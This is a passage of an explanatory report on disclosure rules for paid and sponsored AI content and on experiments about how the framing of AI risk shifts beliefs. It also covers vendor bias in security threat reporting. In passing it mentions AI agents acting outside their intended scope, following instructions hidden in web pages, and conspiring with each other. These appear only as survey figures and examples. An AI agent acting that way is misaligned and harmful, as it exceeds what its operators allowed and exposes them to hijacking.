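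For livestreams, FTC staff recommend repeating the disclosure or keeping it on screen, because viewers can join at any time. They also say the word "paid" isn't enough for an employee or co-owner. Both points could matter for TBPN, which broadcasts for three hours a day. If a host's praise of Codex counted as an endorsement, the host would have to tell viewers that OpenAI owns the show, unless nearly all of them already knew. But a passing remark in a news discussion may not be advertising, and the FTC's examples don't settle this.

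The advertiser, the endorser and any agency between them can all be liable. The FTC expects advertisers to tell endorsers what to disclose, check their posts and act when they don't comply. According to FTC staff, enforcement usually focuses on advertisers and their agencies, though the FTC might pursue an endorser who ignored warnings.

Recent enforcement has had little to do with AI. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance reports that the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies under a separate rule on consumer reviews, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) took the letters as a sign that disclosure remains a priority. Customers can also sue, and a proposed class action accuses the clothing company Gymshark of paying an "army" of influencers without telling viewers, according to Law360's *Gymshark's Paid Influencer 'Army' Hides Ad Deals, Says Suit*.

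Many creators label their posts, but often in words that the FTC considers weak. Everything-PR's *Influencer Disclosures* (2026) looked at 53 creator posts and found that 26 of 39 Instagram captions used "partner" wording, while 7 used "#ad". FTC staff call "partner" ambiguous on its own but think adding the brand's name makes it clearer. The sample is small and comes from a trade site for the public relations industry, so the proportions may not hold more widely.

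### Britain and the European Union

British consumer law bans companies from paying for editorial content that promotes a product unless they disclose the payment. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's own regulator, separately requires advertisements to be easy to recognise as such.

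The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive contains almost the same ban, and its Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a way to label commercial posts. In 2024 the European Commission reported that, of 576 influencers it checked, 97% posted commercial content but only 20% consistently disclosed it.

The EU is stricter than the United States about political messages. Since October 2025, its regulation on political advertising has covered messages about elections and messages designed to influence a law or regulation, and it requires a label that identifies the sponsor. A group that paid a creator to argue against AI regulation in the EU would therefore normally have to be named in the video. Britain's rules on digital political material are narrower and mainly concern parties, candidates, elected officials and referendums.

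### Where the American rules stop

The FTC has no jurisdiction over political advertisements, and the line between political and commercial messages about AI isn't obvious. The FTC defines "product" to include a whole industry, so a paid post about how AI helps busy parents could be an endorsement even if it names no company. If the creator then urges viewers to support a law, the post starts to look political. Build American AI's campaign included both kinds of message. The FTC also has little power over genuine non-profits, so the Future of Life Institute's rule that its creators disclose its support probably goes beyond what the agency could demand.

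A label can also satisfy the FTC without naming the payer. FTC staff think "#ad" at the start of a post would probably work, but that creators should probably name the sponsor if its identity is unclear and would matter to the audience. They also reject labels that name only a middleman. If a video network hires reviewers for a game company, for example, "sponsored by" the network would mislead viewers who think the network is neutral. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit has noted that regulators increasingly doubt whether "ad" or "sponsored" is always enough on its own.

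Even a good disclosure label leaves out the amount paid. Creators can say they were "paid" whether they received $100, $1,000 or one of the $600,000 deals that Google and Microsoft reportedly offered. Knowing the amount would often help viewers judge how reluctant a creator might be to criticise the sponsor.

Disclosure rules partly cover commissioned research. In an example from the FTC, a drug company that pays an outside organisation to study its product and then advertises the results must disclose the funding, even if the outside organisation designed and ran the study. By the same logic, Token should disclose that it paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey when it uses the survey in advertising. But PointGuard AI, which credited the survey to the Alliance alone, hadn't paid for it and so had no connection to disclose. Journalists who repeat the figure don't have to disclose Token's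 payment either, and no one has to publish the questionnaire.

The FTC's disclosure rules are stricter for experts with a financial stake in the company they endorse. Viewers expect a doctor in a television advertisement to be paid but not to own part of the company, so the doctor must disclose the ownership. FTC staff also consider "#advisor" too vague to serve as a disclosure on its own. The rules cover advertising, not academic papers, so they would apply to the undisclosed ties alleged at MIT mainly when Safe Security used the paper to sell its products.

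The FTC considers some paid content deceptive even when the payment is disclosed. This includes a website's rankings if companies can pay for higher places, and reviews that a company pays for on condition that they are positive. If a newsletter sold first place in a ranking of AI tools, the FTC would therefore consider the ranking deceptive, however clearly it was labelled. It is less clear whether this applies to Superhuman, which sells one of the places in its "5 AI Tools of the Day", because a list of five tools isn't necessarily a ranking.

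### Paid political posts in 2026

No U.S. federal rule requires creators to disclose payments from political campaigns, and the Federal Election Commission has never acted on proposals for one, according to *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*, a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. It reports that four states have disclosure rules, all limited to state and local races. Austin (2026), in *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid*, counts only California and Texas. The totals may differ because the articles include different kinds of rules.

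California made the biggest change in 2026. It had required these disclosures since 2023, but its campaign regulator could only ask a court to order a creator to comply, which could take months. A new law, AB 1130, lets the regulator impose fines of up to $5,000 per violation. Legislators wrote it quickly, replacing the text of a dentistry bill in June, and the governor signed it on September 19 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 1130*, 2026).

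The California law wouldn't have covered most of the paid political posts about AI. It applies when a campaign committee pays someone to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure (Stan, 2026, *California will fine paid political posts $5,000*). A video about the danger of Chinese AI or of human extinction doesn't meet that condition unless it mentions a candidate or measure. The Urban Legend campaigns mostly promoted articles about companies and national policy, so the law probably wouldn't have covered them either.

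Other proposals have similar limits. Representative Mark Takano introduced a federal bill in June covering payments from candidates and political committees, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced another in July. A bipartisan bill would cover foreign governments' payments to influencers, according to KSL's *Congress pushes to require social media influencers to disclose some payments* (2026). Miller's *Some ideas to tame the Wild West of campaign 'influencers'* (2026) reports that an Illinois legislator wants to hold both the campaign and the creator responsible for a missing disclosure, though the state's existing law may already require disclosure.

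Payments often pass through several companies before they reach a creator, which makes them hard to trace. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one California campaign hired a strategy firm, which hired a media company, which paid a creator through his agency. Reporters could trace the payment only because California, unlike federal law, requires campaigns to report payments to subcontractors. A congressional candidate listed a payment to the same creator as "staff salary", though the creator had never been on the staff.

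Platform rules can give creators a reason to hide disclosures. TikTok bans paid political posts. A creator who received $22,000 from a campaign for governor said they had agreed to disclose the payment in the comments because TikTok removes posts it identifies as paid political content. For seven of the campaign's posts, reporters found the disclosure only in a hidden section for comments that TikTok had flagged as potentially offensive.

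### The rules applied to four examples

The table applies the American rules to four typical kinds of paid message.

| Example | What the payer or creator must disclose | Who must be able to see it | What the audience still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter slot for an agent security product | That it is an advertisement, unless this is already obvious | Readers of that issue, next to the ad | The price, the sponsor's share of the newsletter's income, and any effect on other articles |
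| Commissioned survey of agent incidents | That the vendor paid, when the vendor uses the results in advertising | People who see the vendor's advertising, but not readers of independent news stories | Who wrote the questions, how respondents were found, and which results the vendor left out |
| Paid LinkedIn post about a coding agent | That the company paid the creator or gave them something of value | Everyone who sees the post, without clicking "more" | The fee, the sponsor's instructions, and any mistakes the agent made off camera |
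| Paid political video about AI policy | Usually nothing. In California, that a campaign committee paid, if the video supports or opposes a candidate or ballot measure | Viewers of the video, where a rule applies | Often who paid, and nearly always who gave the payer its money |

In all four cases the rules concern the payment more than the evidence. The LinkedIn creator can comply fully without mentioning that the agent might follow instructions hidden in a web page, and the vendor can comply without explaining what counts as an incident.

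### How few readers notice

In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 adults a news page containing a sponsored article. They used 12 versions of the label, combining three positions with four wordings. Only 17 people (7%) realised that the article was advertising.

People recognised the advertising more often when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored" than when it used a vaguer phrase such as "brand voice" or "presented by". The Rundown's label, "Together with", is closer to the vaguer phrases.

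Labels in the middle or at the bottom of the article worked better than labels at the top. In a second experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked the eye movements of 60 people. About 90% looked at a label in the middle of the article, 60% at one at the bottom and 40% at one at the top. Readers probably skip the area above a headline because they expect banners there. FTC staff similarly warn that blog readers may miss a notice at the very top of the page because a picture or headline draws their eyes.

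Recognition was also low in a later experiment by Michelle Amazeen and Wojdynski, in which fewer than one in ten of a nationally representative sample of 738 American adults recognised a sponsored news article as advertising. Younger and better-educated people recognised it more often, so the founders and engineers who read AI newsletters may too. People also responded more favourably when the publisher was open about the article's commercial nature, which weakens the commercial case for vague labels.

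When so few people notice a label, it can't change average trust much, even if it strongly affects those who notice it. Suppose that readers who recognise an advertisement trust its claims half as much as they otherwise would. If 7% of readers recognise it, average trust falls by only 3.5%.

These experiments used articles on news sites. A newsletter ad with a sponsor's logo may be easier to recognise, and a creator's demonstration may be harder. No published experiment seems to have tested either for AI products, and the newest evidence on creators, such as NewsGuard's sting, mostly measures whether they disclose rather than how viewers respond. One creator whom Austin interviewed made two labelled ads for a candidate for governor and thought they had influenced his followers, only a few of whom objected. He isn't a neutral judge, but his account fits the idea that a trusted creator can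 disclose a payment and still persuade people.

### How experts respond

Doctors may be a better comparison for security professionals than ordinary news readers are, because doctors judge technical evidence as part of their job. In a 2012 study, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American internists short summaries of trials of invented drugs, and 269 responded. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or no one as the funder.

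The doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high (0.52 times) when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had. For example, if 50% were willing after an NIH-funded trial, about 34% would be willing after the same trial with company funding. The odds were also lower with company funding than with no named funder (0.68 times as high).

But the doctors discounted good trials as heavily as bad ones. Jeffrey Drazen, the editor of the journal that published the study, objected that readers should judge a trial by its design and data instead of its sponsor. Drazen was right that a rigorous trial deserves belief whoever pays for it. Some discount is still reasonable, because the usual quality checks can miss the bias in sponsored drug studies. But readers can't tell from a funder's name how large the discount should be.

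Two later experiments found much smaller effects. Céline Buffel du Vaure and colleagues gave 354 French general practitioners summaries of real drug trials, with or without information about funding and conflicts of interest. The doctors' confidence in the conclusions differed by only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leslie John and colleagues ran a trial covering 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal, randomly choosing which reviewers would see the authors' conflict-of-interest statements. Reviewers rated the manuscripts' quality at an average of 2.74 out of 5 with the statements and 2.70 without them.

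The difference may come from how much else people had to read. The doctors in Kesselheim's study saw a few brief summaries, in which the funder stood out. A journal reviewer has a whole manuscript to assess, and most disclosure statements probably look routine. A security manager who sees "commissioned by" in the fourth paragraph of a news story is probably in a position more like the reviewer's.

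### How disclosure affects the adviser

Disclosure can also change what the conflicted person says. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking students to estimate the value of coins in jars. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned money for accuracy. Advisers could examine the jar more closely and suggested a value to the estimator. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high.

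Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested an average of $16.48. Those who gained from high guesses suggested an average of $20.16 when their conflict of interest was secret and $24.16 when the estimators knew about it. Estimators who knew guessed an average of $6.02 below the advice, compared with $3.35 below for those who didn't. The extra discount of $2.67 didn't offset the extra $4.00 of exaggeration, so the estimators who knew about the conflict guessed $1.33 higher than those who didn't.

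The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, and that they may feel freer to mislead someone they have warned. Either explanation could apply to a newsletter writer who labels a product review as sponsored and then praises the product more warmly than they would in an unpaid review.

The students were anonymous, though, and had no reputation to lose, unlike a creator with 400,000 followers. Sunita Sah later found that disclosure could make advice less biased when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. Sah and Loewenstein also found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest avoided it more often when they would have to disclose it. This may be the best argument for disclosure rules, since they could discourage some deals even if no reader notices a label, though only when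 the creator can afford to refuse.

### Which remedies the evidence supports

Publishing the questionnaire and data is probably the best form of disclosure for surveys and research. In Kesselheim's experiment, the trial's quality mattered more than its funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one. Readers who know only that a vendor paid for a survey have to guess how much to discount its figure. Seeing the questions lets them find what went wrong, as with SailPoint's survey. Most practitioners won't read a questionnaire, but a few journalists or rival researchers can check it for everyone else.

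Naming the payer also has fairly good support, because the doctors in Kesselheim's study reacted differently to a company and a government agency. A label that said only "funded research" would have hidden which one paid. But the name should come with a plain word such as "ad", since "presented by" and a brand name did badly in Wojdynski and Evans's experiment. Viewers may learn very little from the name of a political group. Someone who saw "Build American AI" on a label would still have to look up who was behind it, so a useful rule would also require the names of the largest donors.

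The evidence favours putting the label inside the content, next to the claim it concerns, where people are already looking. Support for simply moving labels earlier is weaker. In a video, the presenter would say the label aloud just before the recommendation. In a news story about a survey, the reporter would name the sponsor in the same sentence as the figure, so that someone who copies that sentence into a slide deck is more likely to copy the sponsor too.

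Separating the funder from the authors would deal with the conflict itself instead of warning readers about it. The Cloud Security Alliance could easily do this by accepting a vendor's money but writing the survey questions and the announcement without the vendor. That should stop a sponsor from choosing wording that suits its product, though nobody has tested how much it would change the results. Vendors could still pay only for surveys on topics that help them, or fund whichever organisation tends to find large dangers. Several vendors and some of their customers could reduce that problem by paying into a shared fund and letting the Alliance choose its own topics, because the customers would gain nothing from an inflated figure.

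## Experiments on whether the framing of AI risk changes beliefs

Most readers overlook the labels on sponsored articles, so the effect of the message itself matters. A framing effect is a change in belief or choice caused by how someone presents the same information. Researchers have tested for framing effects in warnings about AI, mostly among the public. They found small shifts, measured within minutes or hours of the message.

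### How a framing experiment works

In these experiments, researchers write several versions of a text, randomly assign each participant one to read, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment matters because people who choose to watch frightening videos about AI may have been frightened already. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the texts or chance.

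A control group reads nothing, or something neutral. Without one, researchers can measure the difference in beliefs between people who read an alarming article and people who read a reassuring one, but they can't tell which article caused it.

The outcome measured also limits what an experiment can show. Most researchers ask people to rate their concern on a scale, which is easy, but rating concern is very different from deciding whether an agent may send emails without approval. If researchers ask the questions right after people read the text, they also can't tell whether the effect lasts until the next day.

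*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of framing. *Equivalence framing* describes the same fact in two ways, such as saying that a treatment saves 40 of 50 patients or that it lets 10 of 50 die. *Emphasis framing* stresses different aspects of a subject. Most experiments on AI use emphasis framing, and the texts they compare often make different factual claims. A participant who changes their mind may therefore be responding sensibly to new information.

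### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial's call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry is that attention to future risks displaces attention to present ones. If that is right, a security manager preoccupied with rogue superintelligence might neglect prompt injection.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on about 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024. The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about either threats to humanity's existence, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the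 style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. In February the researchers had asked only about capability. They added the other questions after realising that people might be mixing likelihood and impact in their answers.

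The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. In June the researchers also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points. That result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance.

If one worry displaced the other, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

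| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Difference from control | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

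Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction to what the displacement theory predicts, although only one of those six is clearly more than chance. The seventh, the fall in perceived impact in May, fits the theory but just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. June was the better test, because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Based on the June p-value, the true change in perceived impact was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely but a small one is possible. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. Hoes and Gilardi repeat its claim in their introduction, but at the end of their results they say more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

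People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias or lost jobs. But a participant can rate both dangers highly, while a security team that can afford only one new hire has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the result doesn't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise, or to regulators' attention. The experiments therefore don't test Merve Hickok's complaint that money from both camps has drawn attention away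 from civil rights.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the distraction argument, but they accept that talk of extinction could distract people if it dealt only with future systems and explicitly played down current harms. Researchers could test this by giving one more group a text that tells readers to stop worrying about bias.

### Longer texts and human-sounding language

Reading five headlines is much less exposure than listening to an hour of podcasts. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people seven or eight pages to read and tested them on the content. A group of 97 Americans who read articles about catastrophic risks became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe, a belief directly relevant to agents. The researchers didn't find clear evidence either way on whether readers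 became more worried about losing control of AI.

Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers. They also asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so the change in questions may explain some of the fall in confidence. The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable because they asked the same question both times.

Their main experiment tested the effect of wording on 718 other people. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to most opinions. Journalists who write that OpenAI's agents "went rogue" may therefore affect readers less through that phrase than through the facts they report. But the researchers acknowledge that one reading session can't show what years of such language might do.

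### What a campaign's message test measures

Campaigners study framing for a different reason, to find out what will get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public over AI risk, and the paper openly states that mobilisation is the goal.

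The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can call everything important. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

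The test measured which messages people preferred, but did not measure their beliefs before or after. The scores are also relative, so a message could come last and still persuade many people. Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines did raise concern. Trippenbach and colleagues went beyond their data when they concluded that existential messages "fail to mobilize concern or action". They suggest that people push away reminders of death and struggle to imagine an unprecedented danger, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

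The averages also depended on a few sentences. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the mental health theme's average score. Without it, the average was zero, meaning the theme was neither liked nor disliked overall.

Campaigners use such results to choose their messages. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that AI could cause human extinction, but they recommend talking about jobs and children because those subjects get a better response. They also describe vivid stories of present harm as useful "regardless of how common they may be". A vendor choosing an incident for an advertisement might reason the same way. Practitioners who estimate risks from the stories they hear would then be learning from a sample chosen for its emotional effect.

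### Factory robots and news searches

Brauner and colleagues' experiment is closer to the workplace. They gave 1,151 people, most of them employed, a short mock newspaper article about robots that work alongside people. The sample was recruited to represent Germany's workforce by age and gender. Each article was positive or negative and dealt with safety, job security or workers' autonomy. In the safety versions, serious injuries would either fall or rise by 30%.

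Readers easily noticed the slant, and rated the articles very differently on a scale from negative to positive. Their opinions of the robots differed much less. On scales from 0 to 100, the two groups were 5.6 points apart on risk, 3.2 on the robots' overall value and 2.0 on their benefits. (The paper's averages for "risk" appear to be safety scores, because they are higher after the positive articles.)

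Readers of positive and negative articles differed by 0.31 standard deviations in their ratings of risk, 0.16 for value and 0.11 for benefits. With a gap of 0.31, a random reader of a positive article would rate the robots as safer than a random reader of a negative one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the articles made no difference. Nobody read a neutral article, so it is unclear whether the positive or negative articles had more effect.

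Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025), in *The Power of Framing*, asked 600 Americans to search for news six times and pick one of three headlines each time. Depending on the group, the headlines stressed things like conflict, political strategy or a personal story. People's next search tended to resemble the headline they had just chosen, though it resembled their previous search more. The influence of earlier headlines faded with each round.

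The searches covered news in general, so the experiment provides no evidence specific to AI. But it suggests how a headline could affect a practitioner without changing any stated belief. Someone who has just read about a rogue agent may look up more stories about rogue agents and learn less that day about problems such as expired passwords. The participants chose their own headlines, though, so part of the resemblance between the headlines and the searches probably reflects what they already wanted to know.

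When headlines stressed conflict or strategy, people's next searches moved further from the headline they had picked than the control group's did, so dramatic headlines don't simply make people look for more of the same.

### The Harvard event

The most dramatic figure comes from a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. After the talk, Soares discussed the book with Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

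That rise is partly an effect of the answer choices. People picked a range, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint, so around the middle of the scale the median could only stay the same or jump by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 54 didn't change their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

The event had no control group, and people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. Some may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with the speaker and knew what answer the speaker would like, though the survey was anonymous. The speaker also co-wrote the paper. Some interested people reported greater worry that evening, but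 the results don't show how much of the change the arguments caused.

### How large the effects are

The papers use different scales, but most of the changes can be expressed as a share of the range from the lowest possible answer to the highest.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Change as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, February | Existential headlines vs none | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | +7% |
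| Hoes and Gilardi, June | Existential headlines vs none | Same | +6% on the five-point scale, +3% on the ten-point scale |
| Brauner and colleagues | Negative vs positive article | Safety of robots | −6% |
| Brauner and colleagues | Negative vs positive article | Value of robots | −3% |
| Kestin and Soares | After vs before, no control | Chance of catastrophe | +6% |

Hou and colleagues mainly report how strong their evidence is, not how far opinions moved, so their study isn't in the table. The other figures are similar partly by coincidence, since an hour's talk and five headlines are very different treatments.

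An average shift of 6% would rarely make a relaxed manager frightened, but it could matter commercially because a vendor needs only a few more customers to justify an advertisement. Repetition might also increase the effect for someone who reads an AI newsletter every morning. However, these participants read their texts with unusual care and saw no competing message, so a single article in ordinary life may have a smaller effect.

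### Are experts harder to move?

The only one of these experiments that tested warnings about AI on experts found no clear effect. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students and randomly assigned each to read one of four texts: a summary of safety concerns by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, they rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

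Field's survey was too small to show that experts are immune to framing. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is roughly one point on Field's five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved the public by about a quarter of a point. Comparing each expert's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive, but the survey could still easily have missed an effect as large as the public's.

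The experts already disagreed with each other far more than any text was likely to change their views. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5 and people in industry averaged 3.57. Experts who knew more safety concepts tended to worry more. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it.

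The Harvard audience shows a similar pattern. Estimates rose for 60% of those who knew only a little about the subject and 22% of those who knew a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to prove much, and their estimates may not have risen simply because they had already heard the arguments, rather than because they are hard to persuade. If so, a security engineer who has read many articles about prompt injection might ignore another one but still be swayed by a first article about agents that conspire with each other.

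A better test would give the same texts to experts and the public. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) did something close to this, but not with warnings about risk. AI researchers and members of the public imagined that their company's largest model had subjective experience, and said whether they would support the project. The descriptions they read differed in whether the company had safeguards. Based on the published statistics, the description explained roughly 12% of the variation in answers, and being a researcher or a member of the public about 1%. But safeguards are a good reason to change one's mind, so this isn't evidence that presentation easily sways researchers.

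Older experiments in medicine and finance give little reason to think that expertise protects people from equivalence framing. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery was more popular when the researchers described its odds as a chance of surviving rather than a chance of dying, and doctors were about as susceptible as patients. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2005), Michael Haigh and John List found that seeing results more often made people bet less, and that the effect was larger for professional traders than for students.

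Expertise probably helps more with emphasis framing, because an expert can notice what a text has left out. One of Field's respondents dismissed a reading as having "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But a security manager who reads that 65% of organisations had an agent incident may have no better idea of the true rate than anyone else.

### The missing experiment on people who deploy agents

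No published experiment appears to have tested whether framing changes how people set up or secure AI agents. The closest work describes what developers already do. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports that developers of agent products prioritized risks that threatened the agent's performance, user adoption, safety in live use or clients' needs. Reducing a risk often meant restricting the abilities that made the agent valuable. An experiment that measured only people's concern about risk would not capture this tradeoff.

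A useful experiment would recruit engineers, administrators and security managers who choose agents' permissions at work, and randomly give each of them one of four short articles:

- *Alarm.* The article reports the Cequence survey and leads with the 65% of respondents who said agents had acted outside their intended scope.
- *Reassurance.* The article contains the same figures but leads with the 71% who didn't report a measurable impact.
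- *Catastrophe.* The article warns that people could lose control of advanced AI.
- *Control.* The article is about a software topic unrelated to AI or security.

Participants would then set up an agent to handle a company's invoices. Each extra permission, such as reading all email or making payments without approval, would help the agent finish faster but expose the company to more harm. The main outcome would be the number of risky permissions participants grant. They would also divide 100 budget points among hijacked agents, agents' own mistakes, criminals who use agents, loss of control over advanced AI, and ordinary threats such as phishing. If fear of catastrophe displaces other worries, the catastrophe group should give fewer points to hijacking than the control group does. Giving more points to one risk would leave fewer for the others, so this would test for displacement in a way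 that Hoes and Gilardi's ratings couldn't. Four weeks later, participants would set up a different agent to show whether any effect lasted.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about

2 × (2.39 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. The 2.39 allows for three comparisons with the control group, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. Brauner and colleagues' gaps ranged from 0.11 to 0.31, so 0.2 is a reasonable target. That requires about 520 people in each group, or 2,100 in total. If 30% dropped out before the second task, the researchers would need to start with 3,000. Aiming for 0.3 would reduce the total to about 930 before dropouts, but a smaller effect could then go unnoticed.

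Paying 3,000 professionals $50 each would cost $150,000, the amount the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on creators in six weeks. Finding them would be harder, since Field emailed 1,090 experts and about one in ten replied. At that rate, the researchers would have to invite around 30,000 people.

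## How vendor reporting and informal channels shape lists of threats

Until someone runs an experiment like that, the best place to look for bias is in the lists and reports that practitioners plan from. Threat prioritization means deciding which dangers get attention, staff and money first. A security team usually starts from a list that somebody else wrote, and the people who write such lists start from the incidents they have heard about. If some kinds of incident rarely become public, the team can underfund defenses against them without anyone intending it.

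### Where practitioners hear about threats

Cybersecurity Dive reported that security teams most often get the information they need from investigators' published research, which companies or their suppliers then turn into plans. This is reasonable evidence that vendors' reports matter, but the article gave no figures for how much information comes from vendors, colleagues, social media or official bodies, and it predates today's agents.

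These sources would be hard to separate in a survey. An engineer who read Token's 65% figure in SC Media would probably answer "trade press", and one who saw it on LinkedIn would answer "social media", although the figure came from a vendor's survey. It would be more useful to ask people which agent threat last made them change a setting, and then trace that threat to whoever first published it.

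Lenny Zeltser, the security chief at the vendor Axonius, told Cybersecurity Dive that publishing a good report improves a vendor's reputation and "helps bring sales leads". He thought this was why so many reports cover state-sponsored attacks, since basic precautions probably attract less attention.

### Attacks on people who can't pay

The most detailed test of this idea predates AI agents. For *A tale of two cybers*, Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 written by security firms and 71 by independent research centres. They wanted to know whether the firms neglected attacks on activists, journalists, charities and others in civil society, who are attractive targets for governments but poor customers for security firms.

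Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed an attack on civil society. Such an attack was the main subject of 22 reports, a secondary subject of 30 and a passing mention in the other 30. Just eight reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society. Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, had meanwhile tracked the use of such spyware against civil society in 22 countries.

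When the firms attributed an attack on civil society to a government, they named China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. The independent centres attributed more of their cases to other governments, including Mexico's and Ethiopia's, than to those three.

These percentages are hard to interpret alone because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The researchers said their main hypothesis would fail if a majority of reports discussed such attacks, a test the hypothesis could pass very easily. If civil society suffered 10% of attacks, 13% of reports would be more than its share.

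Their case studies are stronger evidence because they compare reporting and targeting for the same attacker. Of 57 commercial reports on APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, 15 mentioned civil society and two made it a priority. But the security firm SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in one APT28 campaign belonged to civil society, second only to the military. We can't calculate the exact gap from these figures because one counts reports and the other counts targets. Still, a reader of most of the reports would have thought that APT28 rarely targeted civil society.

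Another group, Tropic Trooper, had attacked Tibetan activists as well as governments and companies. None of the five commercial reports on it mentioned the activists. One, by Trend Micro, listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among the technical evidence but didn't discuss what it implied.

Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial incentives. A firm publishes some findings for free to attract customers for its paid reports and protection, so it prefers findings that involve an unusual technique, a famous victim and a famous attacker. An ordinary fake email sent to a small charity offers none of these. The researchers drew these criteria from public statements, earlier research and one formal interview with an analyst at a prominent firm.

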